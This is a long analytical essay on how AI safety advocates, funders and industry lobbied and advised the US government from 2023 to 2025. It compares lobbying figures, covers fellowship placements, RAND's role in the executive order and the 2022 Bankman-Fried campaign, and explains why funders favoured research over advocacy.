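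Public Citizen's table of industries lists 63 "advocacy" clients with 425 lobbyists, second only to the technology industry, which had 99 clients and 699 lobbyists. The advocacy row does not measure the size of the AI safety movement, because Public Citizen sorted clients by type of organisation, not by what they wanted from AI policy. According to TIME, civil society groups that lobbied on AI for the first time in 2023 included the civil rights organisation NAACP, the Mozilla Foundation and the Omidyar Network. None of these is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Because of the search terms Public Citizen used, the row could also include a civil liberties group that lobbied only on face recognition.

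Some of the 425 may have worked for business. If 85 percent of the 3,410 pairs were corporate, only about 510 were not. But the rows for advocacy, education, trade unions, research and government add up to 700, so Public Citizen must have classed many lobbyists in those rows as corporate. The table also has no row for general business associations, so the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, which had 123 lobbyists between them, must be counted in another row, plausibly advocacy.

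### What the companies spent

Lobbying totals are poor evidence of how much anyone spent on AI, because each quarterly report gives a single sum covering all issues. The Chamber of Commerce reported $19.08 million for the last quarter of 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2024), which also covered taxes, trade, labour law and its members' other concerns. The American Medical Association spent $21.2 million in a year on lobbying that included AI, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, but most of it presumably went on medicine. The organisations in OpenSecrets' 2023 count spent $957 million in total on federal lobbying, so they can't have spent more than that on AI, and the true amount was surely far smaller.

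Two organisations' totals may cover different activities. The law lets some filers, including the Chamber, use the tax code's definition of lobbying to calculate their spending. For businesses, that definition includes lobbying on state legislation and appeals to the public. ProPublica also warns that some organisations include money that doesn't belong in a federal report. Lobbying firms round what clients pay them to the nearest $10,000.

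With those reservations, the largest technology companies spent far more on lobbying than anyone else in the AI field. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet each spent more than $10 million, according to Henshall. The five biggest technology firms together spent $55.5 million in the first nine months of 2023, the news site Raw Story reported. At that rate, they spent more in a day than the Action Fund did in its first year. Microsoft lobbied on at least 12 of the 48 or more AI bills introduced in Congress that year.

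The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* gives a total of $19,491,000 for Microsoft for 2023 and 2024 together, or less than $10 million a year. This is compatible with Henshall's figure if the total leaves out Microsoft's last reports for 2024, which it probably does, because the centre describes the period as running from 2023 to "now".

Tallies of OpenAI's 2023 lobbying spending conflict. The Center for AI Policy says OpenAI spent $380,000. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere spent only $610,000 combined that year, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Anthropic had already spent $210,000 by the end of September, according to Raw Story. If all three figures were correct, only $20,000 would remain for Anthropic's last quarter and Cohere's entire year.

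That is unlikely, because Anthropic had been spending an average of $70,000 a quarter. If it kept up that pace, it spent about $280,000 over the year, which leaves $330,000 for OpenAI and Cohere combined, so OpenAI's true total was probably less than that. Double counting may have inflated the higher figure. An organisation with its own lobbyists includes payments to outside firms in its total, and the firms report the same payments as income. OpenAI used both in-house lobbyists and outside firms in 2023, so anyone who added up all the reports would have counted some of the money twice.

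OpenAI and Anthropic had small lobbying operations in 2023, closer in size to those of the safety groups than to Microsoft's. According to the Center for AI Policy, OpenAI registered its first in-house lobbyist about a year after it released ChatGPT, which would be around November 2023. Anthropic hired its first in 2024. The Action Fund had two employees, but its registration took effect in September 2023, so it had its own lobbyist in Washington before Anthropic did, and probably before OpenAI.

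But the AI companies depended less on their own lobbyists. Sam Altman could get meetings and invitations to testify without one. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, Google and Amazon had put billions into Anthropic, and trade associations represented the industry as a whole. The Software Alliance's members include both Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies' interests differed on some points, but a young AI company could expect another organization with experienced lobbyists to oppose a burdensome bill. According to Henshall, many companies sounded open to regulation in public but asked for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

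Much of the lobbying on both sides consisted of explaining issues to lawmakers. Craig Albright, the Software Alliance's top lobbyist, told the Associated Press that educating members of Congress was "the primary thing that we do". Krovi described the same approach at the Action Fund. He thought that answering lawmakers' technical questions without asking them to support or oppose a bill built trust. A charity could have done much of this work without using any of its lobbying allowance.

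The industry had more people available to make its case. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who signs the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2023 Annual Report* (2025) as its president, compared the academic's position to trying to explain a point from the front row of a heavy metal concert. He was describing academia, and he has an obvious interest in the matter, but the lobbying records also show that the industry had more people speaking for it.

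### How complete the absence was

AI safety advocates appear to have had no campaign machinery in 2023, but they did have some lobbyists. The records of the three groups name nine people: Krovi, four who lobbied for the Center for AI Policy and four for the Future of Life Institute. Some of them may not have been active in 2023, and the institute's other contract may add a few names. Nine would be about a quarter of one percent of Public Citizen's 3,410 pairs. A fair comparison would use a smaller total, since most of the 3,410 had little interest in whether Congress regulated the most powerful AI systems, but Amazon alone had 35.

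The lobbyists also arrived late. The Future of Life Institute was the only one of the seven groups with a lobbying registration when senators questioned Altman on 16 May 2023 and when the extinction statement came out two weeks later. The first registration for the Center for AI Policy took effect one week before the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments on 21 July. By then the negotiations must have been nearly over. The Action Fund's registration took effect two days before Senator Schumer opened his AI forums, and the Center for AI Policy registered in its own name three weeks after the executive order.

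A lobbyist who starts in September knows few of the aides who have been working on AI since spring, and two employees can't follow dozens of bills. The Action Fund could have afforded more help, since it ended the year with $579,731 in net assets, about four times what it had spent since July.

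## Did safety advocates influence Washington by other routes?

By mid-October 2023, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbyist had been registered for about a month, and people whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy were already working on AI inside Senate offices. These staff were not lobbyists, so they do not appear in the lobbying filings, and neither do the researchers who helped the White House with its executive order or the experts whom senators invited to speak. Critics who wrote about these people at the time thought that safety advocates had too much influence in Washington.

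### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that helps people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, get policy jobs. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in policy work. They then talk to potential hosts, such as congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks, until both sides agree on a match. Horizon pays them to work full time for the host for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. The host directs and supervises the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

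Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship programme itself until Horizon became a separate organisation, and gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. Good Ventures, another foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence, about 19 times what the Action Fund spent in 2023.

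In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was excellent access for a programme about a year old, because aides who had to assess a bill quickly could ask a fellow in their own office.

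Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies now.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He said that former employees of AI companies were sometimes quite critical of those companies. Some placements had nothing to do with AI. One fellow, for example, helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

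This answers the charge, for which nobody has produced evidence, that Open Philanthropy was giving the fellows orders. It does less to answer the milder charge that a funder can shift policy by paying for more people who are likely to share its concerns. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and the Washington Examiner notes that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. A source close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism. But a fellowship in AI policy probably attracts people who already think AI is important and risky.

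The fellows' achievements are hard to establish. Horizon's own profiles credit one fellow with "supporting export controls" on advanced chips at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The effect on careers is clearer. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, found that every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service, although it warned that it was too early to judge.

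### RAND and the executive order

Think tanks received far more of Open Philanthropy's money than Horizon did. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Zwetsloot helped launch, received $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on reducing harm from future AI by October 2023, according to Matsakis. Much of that went to work outside Washington.

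CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, led White House policy on technology and national security before he became president of RAND in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does a good deal of work for the federal government. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action that he expected the White House to take the following week.

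That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4 of the order, according to a letter Senator Ted Cruz sent to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, opposed the order. Section 4 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards and required companies building the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

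Both descriptions could be true, since a think tank can write its initial recommendations as draft text, which officials then rewrite. Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed it. The overlap is good evidence that RAND and the White House agreed, but weaker evidence that RAND did the persuading, because a researcher already advising the White House might recommend measures he knew officials were considering.

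According to Cruz, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for AI risk work in 2023. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives $25 million but doesn't say over what period. Either way, advocates' main funder had paid for expertise at an institution that then helped write the most important US AI policy of 2023. The tax code's lobbying limits did not apply to that help because the policy was an executive order, not legislation.

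### When a bill needs votes

A handful of well-placed advisers can shape an executive order, which takes only one signature, but a bill needs majorities in a committee and in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Blumenthal, for example, had recently proposed licensing AI developers, and the fellow in his office could help draft the bill, explain the technology to him and brief other offices. But the fellow worked for Blumenthal, and if the senator had decided to trade away the licensing section for something he wanted more, the fellow's job would have been to help him do it.

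Horizon had also placed fellows in only 15 congressional offices by 2025, nine held by Republicans and six by Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner. Congress has 535 voting members. The placements in both parties' offices suggest that both found the fellows useful.

A charitable think tank could send its research on licensing to every member of Congress and do some lobbying for a licensing bill, but it could not campaign against members who opposed the bill. An institution that calls itself non-partisan and depends on federal contracts has practical reasons to avoid even the lobbying the law allows.

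Expert witnesses can speak publicly, but the committee decides whom to invite and what to ask. Schumer and his colleagues likewise chose the guests for their forums. When the series opened, critics complained that the Senate was taking its advice largely from chief executives who stood to profit from AI. At the eighth forum, senators heard from some of the best-known people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, including Bengio and Russell, but companies took part in the same session.

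After a hearing, a lobbyist can visit each undecided member, find out what would win their vote, and return with an amendment and an employer or pastor from the member's state. If the lobbyist's allies run a PAC, the member also knows that the PAC will take the vote into account at the next election. Safety advocates had very few people doing this work in 2023. Their other routes were much better suited to influencing the executive branch, where they had their clearest success.

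### The capture charge

Critics said a few billionaires had captured AI policy, but they disagreed about what the billionaires wanted. The critics in Politico's 2023 report expected the network to spare technology companies from immediate rules. Republicans and technology investors later accused the same network of wanting heavy regulation. Both groups believed the established AI companies would benefit, either because Congress would leave them alone or because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors.

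Opponents of regulation soon used the charge. By late December 2023 the House Science Committee had sent a letter expressing concern about how research from groups like RAND might influence NIST's new work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). In July 2024 Cruz opened an investigation, announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He asked four federal agencies to identify staff outside organisations had placed there, and argued that large AI companies were shaping the administration's policy from within.

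Cruz focused on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Lazzaro and the Examiner both write that this law lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress as well as in the executive branch, but Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) describes only placements at federal agencies. Outside funding of government staff predates the dispute over AI safety. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses a Politico report that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt is Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI.

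Cruz had a point about transparency, because agencies do not have to report these placements to the government's central personnel office, whereas a registered lobbyist must name the client. But Lazzaro overstated the secrecy by saying that Open Philanthropy used its influence "covertly". Open Philanthropy listed the grants on its own website and Horizon published a list of its fellows, and Cruz's letter to RAND cites both.

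His claim that the fellows served large technology companies is weaker. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, but by 2024 its parent company, Meta, was helping to lead the campaign against strict AI rules. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is a better argument for the critics. He was a major investor in the company's first funding round in 2021, and the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Matheny was also one of five trustees on a body that oversees Anthropic. These ties were fair grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that anyone changed a policy to benefit Anthropic.

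Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026 show that Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost in this case. Buchanan said that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

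The charge continued after Biden left office. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. That is a good reason to doubt that the money created the distrust. When a planned White House order on AI security collapsed in May 2026, Sacks again accused "doomers" of trying to build a permanent "infrastructure in Washington", according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed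 Trump's AI order?* (2026).

### The industry's answer in 2024

In May 2024 Politico reported that a newer wave of lobbyists had gained the upper hand in Congress. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would give China the lead.

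Several lawmakers had become less supportive of regulation by then. Representative Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI and had talked with IBM and its allies for months, called licensing "the wrong path". Senator Young thought the steps the government had already taken were largely appropriate. He was one of the senators who had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow in October 2023, so having a fellow evidently did not commit a senator to new legislation.

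This sequence suggests that advocates' influence in Congress had depended partly on a lack of organised opposition. Industry had plenty of lobbyists in 2023, but many companies still said publicly that they welcomed regulation, and their lobbyists had not yet united against rules for the most powerful models. Once some of them did, advocates had few people to send to the same offices to respond.

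Lobbying may not be the whole explanation. Lieu's question was reasonable, and a movement with more lobbyists would still have needed a convincing answer to it. Some lawmakers may also have become less alarmed as the technology grew familiar. Politico's reporting can't separate these causes because it shows whom lawmakers met and what they said afterwards, but not what they would have thought without those meetings.

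Trump rescinded the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models before release (Fortune, 2025). By late April, most of the more than 200 AI experts who had joined the government under Biden were also gone, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). Most of them probably had no connection to the safety movement, but advocates who relied on contacts inside the agencies now had far fewer people to call.

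## Why did funders spend so little on lobbying and elections?

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for a large election campaign in 2022 that ended badly. He was one of the richest donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Many early funders of AI safety work came from the same movement. His campaign was about pandemics, not AI, but it had an established lobbying group, a PAC and a candidate of its own, all of which AI safety advocates lacked a year later.

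### The 2022 campaign and the end of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, a former congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a 501(c)(4) group that vetted and endorsed candidates in both parties. A separate committee, Protect Our Future, then campaigned for some of the Democrats on the group's list but none of the Republicans, according to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*. Protect Our Future, a hybrid PAC that began work in January 2022, had raised $28 million by the end of June, including $23 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, according to *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a FactCheck.org profile.

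The brothers turned to elections after Senator Joe Manchin sank a large bill, according to a Puck report quoted by Election Law Blog. Their lobbying group put $12 million into a California ballot initiative on pandemic prevention, and they set out to elect a few members of Congress who would make the issue their top priority. Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million to the California effort. So the main backers of AI safety work were willing to fund a political campaign in 2022, at least for a ballot measure on another subject.

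Nearly half of Protect Our Future's money went into one House primary, in Oregon's new 6th district. The PAC backed Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked in artificial intelligence and disaster relief, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022). He called pandemic prevention his first priority. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* shows that the PAC had spent $24.2 million by 18 August, including $10,452,690 to support Flynn and $935,705 to oppose his rival Andrea Salinas.

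The PAC also funded $846,000 of support for Flynn through Justice Unites Us, a super PAC with a mission to help Asian Americans in politics. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) reported that Flynn, who is white, was the only candidate Justice Unites Us had spent money on, and that it didn't have to name its donor until after the primary. That brings the PAC's total in the race to about $12.2 million. Its direct support for Flynn alone was about 75 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in its first half-year.

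The spending became an issue in the race. By late April no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside money, and OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) said nearly everyone was wondering about the donor's motives. Flynn conceded on election night, 17 May, when early returns had Salinas ahead 41 percent to 19, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

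The PAC also supported Lucy McBath, Robert Garcia and Valerie Foushee, who all won their primaries, although McBath was already in Congress and may not have needed the help. The Oregon result is evidence against spending a very large sum on a newcomer in a crowded race, but it is weak evidence about smaller sums and no evidence about lobbying.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the political money stopped. Gabe Bankman-Fried left Guarding Against Pandemics that month, according to InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, which puts his and his brother Sam's spending on research, advocacy and other projects since 2021 at more than $70 million. Some candidates began to return the donations or give them away, according to a comment on *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a post on an effective altruism forum. A court later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried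 of crimes including fraud.

The campaign struggled to convince people of its purpose even before the collapse. The Intercept (2022) noted that Bankman-Fried also gave to Democrats who favoured cryptocurrency, and the forum post linked 16 of the PAC's 27 candidates to pro-crypto views or to committees that mattered to the industry. This doesn't prove that the concern about pandemics was a cover, but a donor with business interests before Congress will face that suspicion whatever his motives, as Moskovitz and the AI safety groups found a year later.

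Some AI safety funders probably drew back from politics after all this, but the evidence is circumstantial. Open Philanthropy's 2024 call for AI policy proposals mentions neither Flynn nor FTX, and its preference for research predates both. FTX's failure certainly removed the one donor who had shown he would spend tens of millions of dollars on elections.

### What each funder paid for

In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy checked public grant lists to see which major funders had supported 501(c)(4) advocacy groups.

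| Funder | Record with 501(c)(4) groups by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | A significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and no others on its public list |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several, including the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Apparently none |
| Founders Pledge | Excluded them from its AI recommendations and from its fund for catastrophic risks |
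| Longview Philanthropy | None on public lists, but it seems to publish few of its grants |
| Future of Life Institute | Had a 501(c)(4) of its own and seldom funded others, apart from a recent grant to Encode |

Public lists probably understate the total, because some funders say they may not report grants for political work. The lists also describe 2025, not 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still forming in October 2023, so Open Philanthropy's support for it must have come mostly or entirely later. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* says this support went to both the group's advocacy arm and its charity.

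The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which shared other funders' worries about AI, did make grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. But in 2025 it announced that it would cut them back, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. Tax rules made such grants awkward for some other funders. One charity that passes on donations told Green-Lowe that it could send only a limited amount to groups like his each year.

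Open Philanthropy's 2024 *Request for proposals* says that 501(c)(4) groups could receive general support, so the law was not what stopped it from funding lobbying. But Open Philanthropy asked for work in six areas, and most of the descriptions begin with "developing and vetting" policies, legal frameworks or technical tools. The list did not include lobbying for a finished policy, although "other projects" could apply. General support would go mainly to organisations with a record of success, and new organisations with several aims were typically out of scope. A group like the Center for AI Policy in 2023, which had no record and planned to write bills, lobby and organise volunteers, would have found it hard to qualify.

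In the same document, Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropic funding to reduce catastrophic AI risks came to less than $200 million a year, compared with about $10 billion for climate change in 2022. By October 2024, Open Philanthropy had received more proposals than its staff could handle and had raised its standard for considering them further.

Open Philanthropy had not ruled out advocacy. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, said it had already funded policy advocacy by the writer Sam Hammond and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The employee thought Open Philanthropy viewed such work favorably but had taken a while to hire people who could judge it.

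### The fear of backing the wrong law

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written soon after the 2020 election, gives the fullest statement of a funder's reasons. It expresses uncertainty about whether tighter rules in the US and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder may not know whether achieving a goal would be good or bad.

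Suppose, for example, that a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. A second grant costs the same and has the same chance of success, but it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Although the second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, its expected benefit is only 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

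Open Philanthropy is used to funding work that fails, because it hopes that a few great successes will make up for the failures. A grant that does harm is worse than one that fails, since it cancels out some of the successes. Lobbying carries more risk of harm than research does, because officials can ignore a mistaken report, but a mistaken statute may last for decades. By one count, Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year session on average.

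Advocates reply that they can write bills with this danger in mind. A law can expire on a set date unless Congress renews it, or let the regulator adjust the rules as the technology changes. Green-Lowe also thinks the uncertainty had become an excuse by 2025. His basic proposal was to require companies to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He argues that people who oppose every rule should have to say what harm such a requirement would do.

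This is a good answer to someone who doubts that any AI law could help, but a weaker case for funding lobbyists, because advocates do not control what Congress does with a proposal. A campaign for independent audits might end in a law that requires companies to fill in a form and prevents states from requiring more. A funder would have to weigh that risk against the chance of getting real audits, and nobody had good estimates of either.

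By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, thought much had changed, and he listed policies he tentatively expected to improve the odds of a good outcome. So the organisation was starting to settle on policies worth supporting in the same year that Congress became interested in AI, which left little time to build a lobbying group.

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* also describes a success that may have made lobbying seem less necessary. In 1991 two foundations funded a task force that led to a report on securing Soviet nuclear weapons. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for the report's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus among their colleagues within about a month and passed a law that helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. According to a footnote, though, Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already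 working on a similar plan. The research led to a law quickly because two powerful senators already wanted one, and AI safety advocates could not count on finding such senators.

### The fear of making AI partisan

Funders also worried that campaigning would associate AI safety with one party and turn the other against it. The Open Philanthropy employee who discussed advocacy wanted the issue to stay reasonably bipartisan, and was nervous about quick victories won with weak arguments. The 2022 campaign gave reason for concern. Protect Our Future spent money only in Democratic primaries, while Bankman-Fried secretly supported Republicans, as Revolving Door Project recounts.

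Advocates at the Center for AI Policy answered that AI would become a party issue whether or not they took part. They built relationships with offices in both parties, and Green-Lowe advises groups to endorse a bill only if it has sponsors from both. In his experience, even in 2025 Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to see what the Trump administration would say.

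Biden's executive order suggests that advising officials quietly, instead of advocating openly, did not keep AI safety out of partisan politics. Researchers advised the administration, which adopted some of their ideas, and the order then became something for Republicans to oppose. Green-Lowe considers the order a mistake for this reason. He says it made further measures harder to pass and would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, since a company could report that a model looked dangerous and release it anyway. Others in the movement defended the order at the time because they did not expect Congress to act soon, and both sides may be right.

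### Too few people to trust

Clumsy advocates can do damage, so funders wanted experienced people, but few people had both political experience and a serious interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The Center for AI Policy's hiring supports this explanation. In 2024, Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting each new employee, and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year.

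But funders could have done more to train such people. According to Green-Lowe's former colleague, more than ten fellowships prepared people for AI safety research by 2025, and none prepared them to go directly into advocacy. The Horizon fellowships taught people how government works, but placed them with officials and think tanks, not with groups that lobby.

Some funders feared that a weak group would use up the little time congressional staff had for the subject. Green-Lowe himself estimates that an average aide could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. If so, one poor meeting could easily deprive another group of its chance. His former colleague believes that interest grows with contact, and cites Representative Bill Foster, who attended one of the centre's events and later came to others. Foster is only one example, though, and he may have been interested anyway.

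Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* puts much of the blame on the funders' own staff. It argues that the big funders hired mostly academic researchers, who saw the value of research more easily than the value of politics. Green-Lowe looked up the public biographies of people who appeared to work on AI safety grants at five funders. One clearly had experience of political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little experience as 15 percent of an expert each, for a total of 5 political experts (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). On the same scale, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers.

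These weights are his own, and similar backgrounds don't prove biased decisions. Funders also consulted outside experts on politics, although Green-Lowe thinks many of them were too junior. Still, a grantmaker who has never worked in politics will struggle to tell a good lobbyist from one who is merely persuasive, and may reasonably fund neither. The profession was also small, and even in 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at perhaps 30 to 60.

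Funders later tried to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. Open Philanthropy's job advertisement *(Senior) Policy Advisor* sought people from a range of political backgrounds to build coalitions and work on US policy advocacy. Some hires would direct $10 million to $30 million in grants.

### The difficulty of showing results

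Research also gives a funder something to read at the end of the grant. A lobbying group may meet the same aide many times and have nothing to report unless a bill advances. Critics say this led funders to prefer research, and the 2024 call does ask applicants for clear plans and a record of success.

Green-Lowe argues that Congress acts on its own schedule, often after a disaster, and that advocates should have a bill and the right relationships ready when it does. He contrasts this with a charity that distributes bed nets, which can show results within a year or so. His account of how laws pass is plausible, but donors could struggle to tell a group that is preparing well for a crisis from one that is wasting its time, because their annual reports could look very similar.

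This was probably a smaller obstacle for Open Philanthropy than critics suggest. It said it could accept many grants that achieved nothing, and that it worried more about doing harm. But requiring past success still puts new groups at a disadvantage, and almost every AI safety group that could lobby freely in 2023 was new.

### Ties to Anthropic

A less flattering explanation is that Open Philanthropy's leaders did not want to fund pressure on companies close to them. Moskovitz held a large stake in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother is the company's chief executive. A strict licensing law could have cost Anthropic a lot.

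Even the people who raise this point tend to do so cautiously. One online critic stressed that he considered both men sincere, but suspected that knowing and liking a company's leaders makes it easier to believe the company can manage the risks itself. Green-Lowe's former colleague thought profit was an unlikely motive, but found it plausible that some funders considered lobbying premature because they trusted the companies more than he did.

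Open Philanthropy's record fits the milder version of the charge better than the harsher one. It paid for work at RAND, which contributed to an executive order that imposed reporting duties on companies like Anthropic, and it later gave money to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules. The charge also doesn't explain why Founders Pledge excluded 501(c)(4) groups from its AI recommendations. None of this rules out a bias in favour of gentler advocates. Only the funders' internal discussions could settle that, and the Open Philanthropy employee said an increasingly hostile environment limited how open the organisation could be.

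### How much went to research, and how much to advocacy

Two people from the Center for AI Policy tried to measure the imbalance in 2025. Both had worked for a group that needed donations, and they were arguing that donors should give more to advocacy. Their numbers describe the field in 2025, and several advocacy groups had grown since 2023.

Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles such as "communications director" or "government relations associate" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their colleagues did. He left out government employees, most professors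 and students, people who worked on technical safety, and those who opposed any kind of AI governance.

He did not publish the list, because some organisations prefer not to be known as AI safety groups and fear attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He offered to show it to selected people who had a specific objection. Outsiders can therefore repeat the exercise but cannot easily check his decisions. He admits that he judged many cases quickly.

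Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates does not depend much on his most debatable exclusions. He left out the ten people at his own centre, most of whom he would presumably have called advocates. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers raises it to about 4. His use of job titles is a weaker point, because a policy analyst who briefs congressional staff every week counts as a researcher, while someone who runs a group's social media counts as an advocate. Green-Lowe allows for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as effectively as a professional. That still leaves almost three researchers for every advocate.

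He argues that this balance is backwards because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 builders but almost useless to a crew of two. If an extra researcher made each of 56 advocates 1 percent more effective, the gain would equal about half an advocate, so the money would do more good paying for another advocate. Research would be the better purchase only if it made each of them about 2 percent more effective. As evidence that ideas were accumulating unused, he lists eleven policies that academics had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

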